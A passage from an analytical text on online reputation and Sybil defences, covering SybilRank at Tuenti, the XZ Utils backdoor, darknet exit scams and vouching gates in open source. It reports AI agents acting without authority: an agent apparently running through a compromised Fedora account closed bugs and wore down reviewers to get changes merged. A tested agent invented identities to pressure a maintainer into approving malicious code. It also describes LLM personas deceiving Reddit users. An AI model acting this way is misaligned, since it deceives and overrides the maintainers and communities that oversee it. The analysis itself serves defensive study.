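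All this depends on the honest network being "fast mixing", which means that a short walk can end almost anywhere in it. Yu and colleagues tested three real networks of up to nearly a million people, two from social sites and one of scientists who had written papers together, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues adapted the idea for a company that can see its whole network. They tested their method, SybilRank, at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with about 11 million users.

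SybilRank places a fixed amount of trust on a few accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends. After enough rounds, each account would hold trust in proportion to its number of friends, whether or not it was fake. SybilRank stops early, when trust has spread through the honest part of the network but little of it has crossed the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. In a small example with five real accounts and four fake ones, two real accounts start with 648 units of trust between them. The fake accounts hold 98 units after four rounds and 297 after more than fifty.

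At Tuenti, 14 employees were reviewing accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti's August 2011 friendship network, and staff inspected samples of the lowest-ranked accounts. Almost all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. The researchers estimated that reviewing those 200,000 would take about 570 hours and find some 180,000 fakes, while finding as many from user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

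Among accounts ranked above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell sharply to about 50% and then to about 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked alongside real users. Tuenti did not let Cao and colleagues publish how many fakes the method missed. The trial shows that SybilRank is very good at picking accounts for human review, but not how well it would work as a gatekeeper.

### Honest villages that look like fakes

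Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, examined four of these methods, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, and found that they all work in roughly the same way: each ranks people by how well they connect to the member who is asking, which in effect finds that member's own community. This catches fakes if honest people form one big community, but if they form several, the method can't tell an honest but distant community from a set of fakes.

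In one experiment, researchers built a network of 512 honest members and attached 256 fakes to it with 40 randomly placed links. They then gradually rewired the honest part, keeping each member's number of friends the same, until it had become two halves of 256 with only five links between them. The methods for detecting fakes did well at first, but by the end they were close to guessing.

This happens because about 20 of the 40 attack edges in the final network connect the fakes to the asker's half, while only five links connect that half to the other honest half. The fakes are therefore better connected to the asker's half than the honest people in the other half are.

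Viswanath and colleagues found the same pattern when they attached fake identities to eight real networks, including groups of students, physicists and Wikipedia editors. The more a network divided into communities, the worse the methods did, with a correlation of −0.81. Attackers who know the asker's position in the network can do still more damage by linking to people nearby. SybilRank partly addresses this problem by first identifying the communities and choosing some trusted accounts in each. This requires an authority that can see the whole network and has staff to check the accounts.

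Alvisi and colleagues asked how many attack edges it takes to hide the bottleneck. They copied a real network, treated the copy as fakes, and let the fakes send one friend request for every friendship in the original. They measured the bottleneck by "conductance", the number of links leaving a group divided by the total number of links its members have, taken for the group where this ratio is smallest. In their sample of about 63,000 Facebook users in New Orleans, conductance was 0.020 before the attack. If real users accepted 1% of the requests, it fell to 0.005, which exposed the attack. If they accepted 10%, the fakes gained about 81,000 attack edges, or 1.3 per fake, and conductance was 0.020 again, so it no longer distinguished the attacked network from a healthy one.

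Fakes also don't always cluster together. Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied Renren, a Chinese social network, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2014). Cao and colleagues report that in earlier work on the same site, Yang's team found that about 70% of the fakes it had detected had no links to other fakes. They had made friends with real people one at a time. Tuenti, by contrast, admitted people only by invitation, so every fake there started out with a link to whoever had invited it, often another fake. This probably helps to explain why SybilRank did so well there.

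Alvisi and colleagues advised against trying to judge every account. Instead, a member can ask for a list of, say, the 500 accounts most worth trusting given their own position in the network. A random walk that keeps restarting at that member will produce the list, because people within a community are densely linked even if the network as a whole is not. This helps people choose whom to share files with or whose reviews to read, but it doesn't help a bank decide about an applicant from the other end of the country.

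### The price of an attack edge

In the examples above, each attack edge lets through at most 5 units of trust, or about 10 fake identities. Limits of this kind protect a network only while honest people's trust is hard to win, because every further edge raises the total. Yu and colleagues acknowledged this and listed ways an attacker might gain more edges, but they dismissed the obvious one, making friends with many honest users, as "quite difficult to do on a large scale".

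Fake accounts never had much difficulty befriending real users on ordinary social networks. In 2011 Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. Strangers accepted about 19% of their friend requests, and friends of those new friends accepted 59%. Overall, users accepted 3,055 of 8,570 requests, or 36%, well above the 10% at which the bottleneck vanished in New Orleans. Facebook's automatic defences caught only a fifth of the accounts, and users had already reported nearly all of those, according to Cao and colleagues.

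That comes to 30 attack edges per account. At the same rate, about 3,300 accounts could win 100,000 edges in two months, which under SybilLimit is enough for fake members to equal a million honest ones in number. The bots of 2011 won their edges with attractive profile pictures and random quotations from the web, although they could not hold a conversation.

The accounts themselves cost very little. A University of Cambridge study, published in *Science* in December 2025, tracked the price of getting a fake account through the text-message check that most platforms require. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, so a thousand fakes with British phone numbers would cost about $100. The differences suggest that the phone check, too, works best where it relies on a state document, since Japan requires SIM card buyers to identify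 themselves.

Researchers have tried to protect the bottleneck with two systems that use people's behaviour as well as the links. Boshmaf's later system, Íntegro, predicts which real users are likely to accept a fake's request, then lets less trust flow through them. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a deployment at Tuenti it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank, and that its predictions only had to be better than chance. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which Facebook tested on new accounts that had sent only a few friend requests. SybilEdge looks at whom an account sends requests to and how those people respond, since they tend to respond differently to fakes. It ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user over 90% of the time. Both methods become less effective if fakes are so convincing that careful people accept them as readily as careless people do.

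Cao and colleagues suggested another way out, which was to count only strong relationships. SybilGuard had asked for that from the start. A friend request takes one click to accept, but a colleague or a close friend is somebody with whom one has exchanged hundreds of messages, and until recently an attacker had to pay a person to write them. If the writing costs $50 for each friendship, 10,000 attack edges cost half a million dollars. If a language model does it for 50 cents, they cost $5,000, and at 10 fakes per edge they let in 100,000 fakes. (Both prices are invented for the sake of the sum.)

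Several experiments from 2025 bear on whether people would notice. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges picked it 73% of the time, so it passed for human more often than the real people did. But the chats were short, and the judges shared no acquaintances with the program whom they could ask about it.

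Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a longer test on people without their knowledge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and collected more than a hundred deltas. In a draft, the researchers reported a success rate three to six times that of human commenters and said no user had raised the suspicion that AI wrote the comments, though Reddit's filters removed some of the accounts. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

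Awarding a delta credits an argument without vouching for the person who made it. The experiment is better evidence that invented people can go unnoticed in a community with attentive members and strict rules. Their invented biographies also helped persuade members, who had no way to check them.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, comes closest to measuring how hard it is for an attacker to create an attack edge. Gilad Gressel and colleagues had volunteers exchange messages for a week with partners who, unknown to them, were either people or AI programs. The volunteers reported more trust in the programs, and 46% of them did what the program asked, against 18% for the human partners. The study was small, and its human operators may have been less skilled than professional swindlers. But it measured trust built up over days, which SybilGuard's designers assumed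 attackers could not easily win.

None of these experiments measured how many real members would sign a stranger's key or risk money on a stranger's word, but they make it hard to believe that a tie formed entirely through text is still hard for an attacker to form. SybilGuard's members were supposed to agree on their passwords by phone, which isn't much safer than text now that software can clone voices.

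A network can respond by recording only ties between people who have met in person. A program can't do that, so an attacker would have to hire somebody to go in its place. But the rule would also shrink the honest part of the network. Many people who work remotely, live far from other members or have recently moved know their colleagues only through a screen, and dropping those links would cut them off from the rest. Any of these methods would then treat them as Viswanath's software treated the second village, because they would have fewer links to the asker than a well-organised set of fakes.

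## Reputations that are built to betray, stolen or sold

An account with one real owner and years of good conduct can still be used to defraud the people who trust it. Defences against Sybil attacks don't prevent this, because there is no false identity to find. The owner may have behaved well only to gain trust, or someone else may have stolen or bought the account, so that its record describes the previous holder.

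### What a good name costs and what it fetches

Suppose that becoming trusted costs *K* in money, work and waiting, and that a member who then cheats everyone relying on him takes *G*. He also loses *L*, the income his old name would have earned him until he has another one as good. If he can come back under a new name, cheating pays when

*G* > *K* + *L*

The honesty condition for the Maghribi traders did not include *K*, because everybody knew a cheat by face and family, so he couldn't become someone else. When a new name is easy to get, the threat is weaker because the cheat gives up less to get one and can resume trading sooner.

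Someone who joins a group only to rob it never wanted the income, so *L* is zero for him and a boycott afterwards does not punish him. The group's only protection from him is *K*, the effort of becoming trusted, which until recently meant months or years of competent, patient work.

### Two years of helpful patches

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), but a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) counts only about ten people active in the project's chat channel.

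On 29 October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, emailed the project a small, harmless patch. More followed, and Collin first accepted one in February 2022. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that in April a "Jigar Kumar" complained that one of Tan's patches was taking too long, though Collin had already accepted four. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anybody still maintained the Java version. In June Kumar wrote that progress "will not happen until there is new maintainer".

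Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that this was an unpaid hobby. Ens sympathized and suggested that Collin hand over the project. On 29 June Collin described Tan as practically a co-maintainer already. The journalist Brian Krebs later noted that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else, not even in leaked data, so the complainers were probably invented. SybilRank would have ranked accounts like these at the very bottom, but they didn't need anybody's trust to convince one tired volunteer that his users were losing patience.

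By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release. That month Tan also had a Google service that automatically tests the software send its bug reports to Tan. In June a "Hans Jansen", otherwise unknown on the internet, contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later needed, and Tan then switched the improvement off in Google's tests.

The attack came on 23 and 24 February 2024. Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, where nobody expects readable text. The script that activated it was only in the package Tan prepared for distribution, not in the public source code. On certain Linux systems, the malicious code let anyone holding the attacker's secret key run commands on a server without logging in. Tan then lobbied a Fedora packager to adopt the new version, and Jansen reappeared to ask Debian to do the same.

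Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a machine were using an unusual amount of processing power. He traced the cause to XZ and reported it on 28 March, 29 months after the first patch. Przymus and Durieux say the discovery was partly luck.

Tan did not impersonate a real person. The same party used the name throughout, and a digital signature on every patch would only have confirmed that. Tan's record of contributions was also mostly genuine. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects, and most of the legitimate work on XZ is still in the source code, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025).

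A few things look odd in hindsight, such as the redirected bug reports, but each had an innocent explanation at the time. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates the first suspicious change to November 2021, but leaves open whether it had anything to do with the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux, who went through the project's messages and code changes by hand, found that Tan mainly wrote code in 2022 and did most of the maintenance in 2023, including translations and the build system, which is help a burnt-out maintainer would welcome.

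### Markets that leave with the deposits

Darknet market operators have a more ordinary motive, because they hold large sums in buyers' deposits. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest markets, carried out what users call an exit scam, shutting the market down and disappearing with deposits that observers estimated at about $12 million. Wall Street Market's operators did the same in April 2019 with about $11 million, according to US prosecutors, though German police arrested three suspects soon afterwards.

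Both markets had dealt honestly for a long time, and their honesty was not necessarily a trick. Suppose a market takes a 4% commission, holds half a month's sales at any time, and discounts future income by 1% a month. Its future commissions are then worth about four months' sales, so it would lose by stealing the half month it holds. If there is also a 10% chance each month that the police close the site, future commissions are worth only about a third of a month's sales, and stealing the deposits pays. Both amounts grow in proportion to sales, so a bigger market is no safer. By this reasoning, honest operators turn to theft when they expect the market to close soon, and buyers can rarely tell how long the operators expect it to last.

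Sellers do this on a smaller scale. A well-rated seller may ask buyers to release their payments early, collect as many orders as possible and send nothing, and the buyers who paid attention to the ratings lose the most.

### When patience becomes cheap

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains a JavaScript database called PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender described itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to fix some open issues, starting small to prove its quality. Socket, the security company where Lawson works, found that the sender's GitHub profile, which did not mention AI, was created on 1 February. Within about two weeks the account had made 103 code submissions to 95 projects, 22 of which had accepted some of its code.

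Nobody has shown that the agent or whoever ran it meant any harm, and the code may well have been useful. Having twenty-odd patches accepted is also far less than having control of a project. But the two-week-old account already had a record of work that 22 sets of maintainers had approved.

Agents also have a reason to hide that they are AI. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared submissions to the same projects, looking at code that sets up servers and networks. Maintainers accepted work from openly declared agents less often for nearly every type of change, but not when the agent's part was hidden. Maintainers may examine declared agents' work more closely, or people who hide an agent's involvement may check its work more carefully. Either way, a declared agent has more difficulty building a record than an undeclared one.

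Invented prices illustrate how this changes *K*. If a skilled programmer spent 29 months on Tan's campaign at $7,500 a month, it cost about $218,000. If one such campaign in ten succeeds, the prize has to exceed about $2.2 million for the campaign to be worthwhile. If an agent does the same work for $100 a month, the prize only has to exceed $29,000. Small software projects, hobby clubs and local marketplaces then become reasonable targets, though nobody would have spent two years infiltrating them before.

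AI can't make an account age faster, but one operator can leave hundreds of accounts to age at the same time, each doing a little useful work every week. AI can also easily imitate the accounts that supported Tan. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that an agent under test had invented online identities to press a maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

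### An old account under new control

A thief who takes over somebody's account only has to get the password, and bears neither *K* nor *L*. The owner bore *K* over many years and will suffer *L*, because the community's punishment falls on the name.

The Fedora project, which makes a widely used version of Linux, had a case of this kind in the spring of 2026, if the owner of the account involved is telling the truth. He was an occasional volunteer, and *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an LWN article, traces his activity in the bug tracker back to at least 2016. On 7 April the account began to change the priority of bugs for no apparent reason. From mid-May it regularly assigned itself bugs, dozens in all, in software it had no part in, and closed others with confident explanations that were sometimes wrong. According to AI Beat (2026), about seven weeks passed before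 a developer, Yanko Kaneti, noticed the changes and raised them in a chat channel.

Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora testing, then went through the account's history. On 27 May he wrote to the owner, copying the project's mailing lists, assuming that the man was running an AI system without supervision. The worst incident involved Anaconda, Fedora's installer. To fix a bug, the agent had proposed preserving a startup option that had no visible connection to it. When reviewers objected, the agent produced one plausible justification after another until the overwhelmed maintainer accepted the change. An Anaconda release on 26 May included two of the agent's changes, which the team removed in the next release a week later.

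The stolen reputation probably had little to do with that success. The agent sent the Anaconda changes from a different GitHub account with a similar name, and Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team wrote that it had looked at first like a new, eager contributor. The agent got the code accepted by arguing tirelessly. The old account did help in the bug tracker, where its privileges let the agent reassign and close bugs. However, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) suggests that a contributor's standing affects whether maintainers accept AI-written code, much as it long has for code written by people.

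The owner replied that his credentials had been compromised, that he was not behind the AI system, and that he had regained control of his accounts. He said he would use a code word to mark anything he had personally checked. Williamson wasn't sure whom he was talking to, because the GitHub account that the reply gave as genuine was an hour old and the emails didn't read like the owner's earlier ones. He set out three possibilities but did not feel qualified to choose among them: the owner was telling the truth, he had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled his mailbox. The code word couldn't help, because anyone who controlled the mailbox could have typed it.

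The motive is also unclear. AI Beat thinks the agent was preparing an attack, because its targets included the installer, a tool that grants administrator rights and another that submits packages for building. But the agent also sent patches to an image viewer and an audio program, which fit that theory badly, and Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious. Kolman worried that the early stages of a real attack like the one on XZ would look much the same.

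Fedora already had a policy that holds human contributors responsible for their AI-assisted work. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* points out that the policy could not apply to a stolen account. The project turned to authentication instead. In *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*, gotmax23 proposed requiring a second login factor, such as a one-time code, for the people with the widest power to change Fedora's packages. An administrator counted 114 of them and found that 59 had no second factor. The steering committee, FESCo (2026), gave them until 24 September to add one or lose the privilege.

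The change was overdue, since Fedora had only recommended it after the XZ attack two years earlier. It would not have stopped this incident, because the bug tracker has separate accounts and the one in question belonged to an occasional contributor, not to one of the 114. Attackers can also trick people into handing over one-time codes, as the Dutch bank cases showed. Fedora also removed inactive packagers in late November, according to Tauqeer (2026) in *This Week in Fedora*, which reduces the number of neglected accounts that could be stolen without anyone noticing.

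### Names for sale

Selling a reputation can be an ordinary business deal, as when someone sells a restaurant or a dental practice along with its name. In *What's in a Name?* (1999), the economist Steven Tadelis modelled a market in which customers see a firm's name and record but not a change of owner. He found that names always trade, and that good firms can't be the only buyers of good names. If they were, customers would pay firms with good names so much more that bad firms would want those names too.

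In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), George Mailath and Larry Samuelson concluded that competent firms tend to buy average names, because they can improve them, while incompetent firms find it profitable to buy excellent names and use up their reputations. A buyer who means to cheat also prefers an excellent name, and will pay up to *G* for it.

The trade in reputations can also encourage honesty. A seller about to retire has no future income to lose, so *L* is close to zero and he is strongly tempted to finish with a swindle. If he can sell his name for a good price, he has a reason to keep it clean until the last day. Tadelis developed this argument in later work. It depends on customers not noticing the sale, because nobody would pay for a name that lost its value when it was sold.

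In 2020, the developer of The Great Suspender, a browser add-on with about two million users, sold it to a buyer whose identity was not public. The new owner took over its name, reviews and installed copies, and in February 2021 Google removed the add-on because it contained malware.

Social media accounts are traded openly, although the platforms forbid it. Mario Beluri and colleagues, in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024), followed 11 trading sites for five months and found about 38,000 accounts on offer, at a median price of $157. These are asking prices, and many buyers probably want an audience for advertising rather than a disguise. Still, they put a rough ceiling on *K*, because somebody who can buy a convincing history for $157 doesn't need to spend three years building one.

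A digital signature doesn't prevent the sale of a reputation, because the seller can hand over the secret key together with the account. Every signature will then verify, and the record will appear to belong to the same party as before. Even an honest buyer is at risk, since the seller can't prove that he didn't keep a copy of the key. Locking the key inside a device makes the transfer less convenient, but people can sell devices. The problem is worse for AI agents, whose identities can be designed to be transferable.

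### Limiting what a good name can do

If no member can take more than *K* by cheating, nobody gains by building a good reputation in order to exploit it. A group can enforce that limit by capping what any member may do alone, however good their record. Some darknet markets have offered deposits that move only when two of three parties (buyer, seller and market) sign, so the operators can't take the money on their own. Few buyers seem to have bothered with the extra steps. For software, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several parties review each component, so that no single maintainer's word is enough.

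In a project like XZ, a second reviewer is hard to find. Collin had nobody else, which is why he welcomed Tan, and "Hans Jansen" would no doubt have volunteered for the role. Caps also have to fall as *K* falls. If AI makes it easier to build a trustworthy-looking name, the group has to lower the cap for everybody, including honest members who have been there for twenty years, and a good record is then worth less to them.

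Maintainers can also judge the work and ignore who sent it. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that a contributor's reputation can't fully replace evidence about a particular change, because reviewers can now learn little from a name about how the person produced the work. Fedora's reviewers did examine the agent's work, and they objected to it for good reasons before giving in. The Context (2026) explains why they gave in. Sending work back for revision puts pressure on a person who dislikes rejection and cares about their reputation, but an agent can keep rewriting its defence forever, while the reviewer's time is limited.

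Tan's method would have gotten past many reviewers too, because the payload looked like test data and the trigger was missing from the public source. On the day of the discovery, the Linux distribution Arch switched to building XZ from the public source instead of the maintainer's package, which removes one place to hide malicious code. But review only works when there is something to inspect. A bank can't inspect a loan repayment that hasn't happened yet, so it still has to judge the borrower.

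Delay did more than anything else to limit the damage from XZ. Tan published the backdoored version on 24 February 2024 and Freund reported it 33 days later. By then it had reached the test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run, which adopt new software slowly. Przymus and Durieux think Tan was aiming for a Red Hat release due at the end of April. A one-week wait would also have kept the faulty changes out of Fedora's installer, since Williamson raised the alarm the day after they shipped.

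Waiting to install a new version helps only if somebody else uses it in the meantime and investigates anything strange. If everyone had waited five weeks, Freund would have noticed the slow logins five weeks later. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and an attacker who knows its length can write code that stays dormant until it ends.

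## Newcomers and outsiders: who is shut out and who is let in

Lower caps and longer waits protect a group against members who build a good reputation in order to betray it. These precautions affect newcomers most, because they have no record to show. Groups often distrust newcomers out of prejudice or habit, but they also have a practical reason. If anyone can freely take a new name, distrust of new names helps keep the old members honest.

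### Why honest newcomers pay for cheats

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled a large community whose members deal in random pairs, occasionally make mistakes, eventually leave, and can change their names at any time for free. If members trusted everybody without a bad record, a cheat would lose nothing, because he could return under a new name and they would trust him again.

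Members can deter a cheat who returns under a new name by treating every stranger badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call making newcomers "pay their dues". The agent in the Maghribi example earns 10 a season and could steal 45, so the dues have to cost him at least 45. That takes seven seasons without pay, because he loses those earnings after the theft and values income a tenth less for each season he has to wait for it. Honest newcomers look just like him, so they also have to work seven seasons without pay.

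| Gain from one theft | Unpaid seasons needed | Share of the value of membership an honest newcomer loses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 27% |
| 45 | 7 | 52% |
| 80 | 21 | 89% |

If members of a large community trusted newcomers only until somebody cheated, they would be suspicious of them all the time, because somebody has always cheated recently, even if only by mistake. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement in their model produces significantly more cooperation than dues do.

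The community can instead charge an entry fee of 45 and trust people from their first day. Then nobody wastes seven seasons, but the fee keeps out anyone who doesn't have the money or would trade too little to earn it back. Many darknet markets ask new sellers for a bond, and some waive it for sellers who can prove a good record elsewhere.

Entry requirements deter a cheat only if he has to meet them separately for every account. AI agents can tend hundreds of accounts at once, so waiting periods and small useful tasks no longer deter him. To keep the same protection, a community has to ask for something else that is scarce, such as money, a meeting in person or an existing member's endorsement, and some honest people will find each of these hard to provide.

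Friedman and Resnick preferred names that are free but irreplaceable. An issuer would give each person one certificate per community, using cryptography that prevents the issuer from learning which name belongs to whom. Newcomers wouldn't have to accept worse treatment at first, because a cheat couldn't return as a newcomer. But this scheme still requires the kind of trusted agency that Douceur thought necessary.

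### What a first review is worth

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais measured how much newcomers lose by having no record. On oDesk, a freelancing website, she offered ten-hour data-entry jobs at up to $3 an hour. She hired 952 applicants at random and left public evaluations of their work. Over the next two months, the inexperienced workers she had hired earned nearly three times as much as similar applicants she had turned away. The sums were small, but the groups differed only in that one had received a first job and a review.

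Pallais's explanation is that the first employer to try an unknown worker spends time and risks a bad result, while every later employer can use the information this produces. Each employer would therefore rather wait for somebody else to go first. By her estimate, the market as a whole gained more from the experiment than it cost. Under reputation systems, newcomers therefore tend to get too few first chances, even where nobody is prejudiced.

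When a newcomer has no record, people also guess from whatever else they can see. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent booking requests to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in five American cities. The guest accounts were new and identical except for the names. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% from those with distinctively African American names. The gap was widest among hosts who had apparently never had a black guest.

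In *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* (2020), Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang ran similar experiments with 1,801 hosts. Among guests without reviews, they found an even larger gap of 19 percentage points between the two sets of names. When guests had one positive review, hosts' acceptance rates for the two sets were statistically indistinguishable. Even a blank review narrowed the gap, but a guest's own description as tidy and friendly did not, apparently because hosts wanted evidence that someone else had already hosted the guest.

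Reputation has an advantage over a passport here, because a passport would have confirmed the name that hosts were discriminating against. But to get a first review, a guest has to find a host who will accept someone without one. At the acceptance rates Edelman and colleagues measured, that takes an average of 2.0 requests for a guest with a white name and 2.4 for a guest with an African American name. The guest has to make the extra requests again on every new platform, unless their reviews can move with them.

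*Gender Differences and Bias in Open Source* (Josh Terrell and colleagues, 2017) found that open-source projects accepted about 72% of code submissions from women outside the project if their profiles did not reveal their gender, and about 63% if they did. Acceptance was also lower for men whose profiles revealed their gender, but the difference was smaller.

### Whom the merchant guilds kept out

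Newcomers may eventually earn full standing, but some groups never admit certain people. Sheilagh Ogilvie, who disputed Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, studied merchant guilds across Europe over eight centuries in *Institutions and European Trade* (2011). Guilds commonly refused women, Jews, foreigners, peasants and craftsmen. They also charged entry fees and favoured members' sons.

Guild members knew and trusted one another, as reputation theory predicts. Ogilvie argues that they used this closeness mainly to keep prices up and competitors out, and that it did little to build trust between members and outsiders. In her account, trade flourished most where guilds lost their privileges early, as in the Dutch Republic and England.

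Greif, Milgrom and Weingast defended the guilds in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994). A medieval ruler could rob a visiting merchant without much fear of losing other merchants' trade. A guild could deter this by ordering all its members to boycott the town, but only if it could also punish members who broke the boycott. For that, membership had to be worth something, so on this view protecting merchants required some exclusion.

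Both accounts may be right about different guilds, but an outsider could not tell whether a rule was meant to keep out swindlers or rivals. A refused applicant could not demonstrate honesty, since only members could build a record. A passport office at least publishes its rules and gives applicants someone to appeal to.

### Vouching for strangers' code

Since AI made plausible code easy to submit, open-source projects have set their own limits on who may take part. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released Vouch, a tool that requires a known contributor to vouch for a stranger before the stranger can contribute. He said AI had removed the natural barrier to entry that let projects trust strangers by default.

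A project that uses Vouch keeps a plain text file of accounts that contributors have vouched for or "denounced". When somebody submits code, software checks the file and can automatically close the submission if nobody has vouched for the sender. A contributor vouches by writing a comment on the code-hosting site GitHub. Hashimoto wrote that he was "not the value police for the world", and each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

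A vouch here means only that an account's work is worth reviewing. It doesn't establish who the person is or that they have no other accounts. It also doesn't let the newcomer vouch for others, because projects can keep a separate list of people allowed to vouch. GnuPG similarly distinguishes a valid key from a trusted signer.

Projects can also combine their lists, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* describes, so that someone accepted by one project doesn't have to start again in the next. This would help honest newcomers, but an impostor would need to convince only the least careful project in the network, and a false denunciation could shut someone out of all of them.

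In *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer presented an index that collects every Vouch list it can find on GitHub and computes one score per user, giving more weight to vouches from projects with more stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. He planned to let projects admit people automatically based on the score. Cheng and Friedman showed that this kind of public score is vulnerable if it depends only on the pattern of links. Weighting by stars would help only if stars were hard to fake, and in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2025), Hao He and colleagues found a large trade in fake stars.

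### The maintainers' case

Maintainers, including one at the plotting library matplotlib, argue that code has become easy to generate but not to review. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compares the rules of 67 open-source projects, matplotlib among them. Some ban AI contributions altogether, some hold a human responsible for them, and others insist on their usual standards.

cURL, a data-transfer program that is part of most phones and cars, used to pay people who reported security flaws. AI-written reports cut the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*), and the project ended the rewards in January 2026. If checking a report takes half an hour (an invented figure), the time volunteers needed to find one real flaw rose from three hours to between ten and fifteen.

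Blocking accounts after they send bad submissions doesn't help much. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 submissions that maintainers had marked as AI "slop", or low-quality generated work. They came from 1,074 accounts, at least half of which had sent only one. By the time a project blocks an account for its first bad submission, it has already spent time reviewing that submission. This illustrates Friedman and Resnick's argument, and it favours a list of people to let in over a list of people to keep out.

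The same study shows how rough these judgements can be. Most maintainers gave no reason for closing or marking a submission, and some said only that it looked like AI to them. Only 14% of the submitters had disclosed using AI. Maintainers had marked submissions in only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two projects accounted for more than 40% of the marked submissions. Many projects may not have bothered with a label, but a gate that makes sense for the most overwhelmed projects may be unnecessary for most others.

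### What closing the door costs a project

Afroz and colleagues followed 294 popular projects from 2023 to 2025 and estimated what would have happened in 2025 if the earlier trends had continued. People who contributed to a project only once sent about 6% more code submissions than expected, but their acceptance rate was about 18% lower than expected, at roughly four in ten instead of half. Regular contributors' acceptance rate fell by only about 3%.

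That drop reflects everything that changed in 2025, and Afroz and colleagues can't tell how much came from worse submissions and how much from warier reviewers. Either way, a newcomer's good first patch now arrives among many poor ones, and reviewers have less patience for all of them.

Their figures also suggest that newcomers may not cause most of the extra work. Of roughly 520 additional submissions a week, about 500 came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once. That group includes prolific new arrivals, but also long-standing members who now work faster with AI. Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line change to Node.js, which runs JavaScript on web servers, that a member of the project's technical committee generated with an AI tool. More than 80 developers signed a petition against AI-assisted contributions. Vouch would have let the change through because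 it came from an established member.

A project loses little work at first when it shuts out casual contributors. A study by Gustavo Pinto and colleagues, which predates AI coding tools, found that they made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the changes. The harm comes later, because nearly every maintainer was once a casual contributor. Afroz and colleagues warn that a project that shuts out newcomers can look healthy for years while it runs out of future maintainers. It may then end up in the hands of an attacker. The exhausted volunteer who maintained XZ Utils alone had nobody to hand over to except Jia Tan, who planted a backdoor in it.

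Perhaps for this reason, maintainers are lukewarm about identity-based gates. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and 39% said they were likely to require verified identity or a trusted member's endorsement. Far more favoured stricter automatic tests (73%) or asking contributors to show that they understood their submission (67%).

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences in a survey that asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they would judge AI-written code from a newcomer. They cared more about whether the newcomer visibly took part in the review, by answering questions and revising the work, than about the reputation on the newcomer's profile. Newcomers can meet that standard on their first day. But an AI agent can answer questions too, and the one that wore down Fedora's installer team kept doing so. None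 of these studies compared projects that adopted a vouching rule with similar ones that didn't, so how much such a rule hinders newcomers is still unmeasured.

### arXiv asks for an introduction

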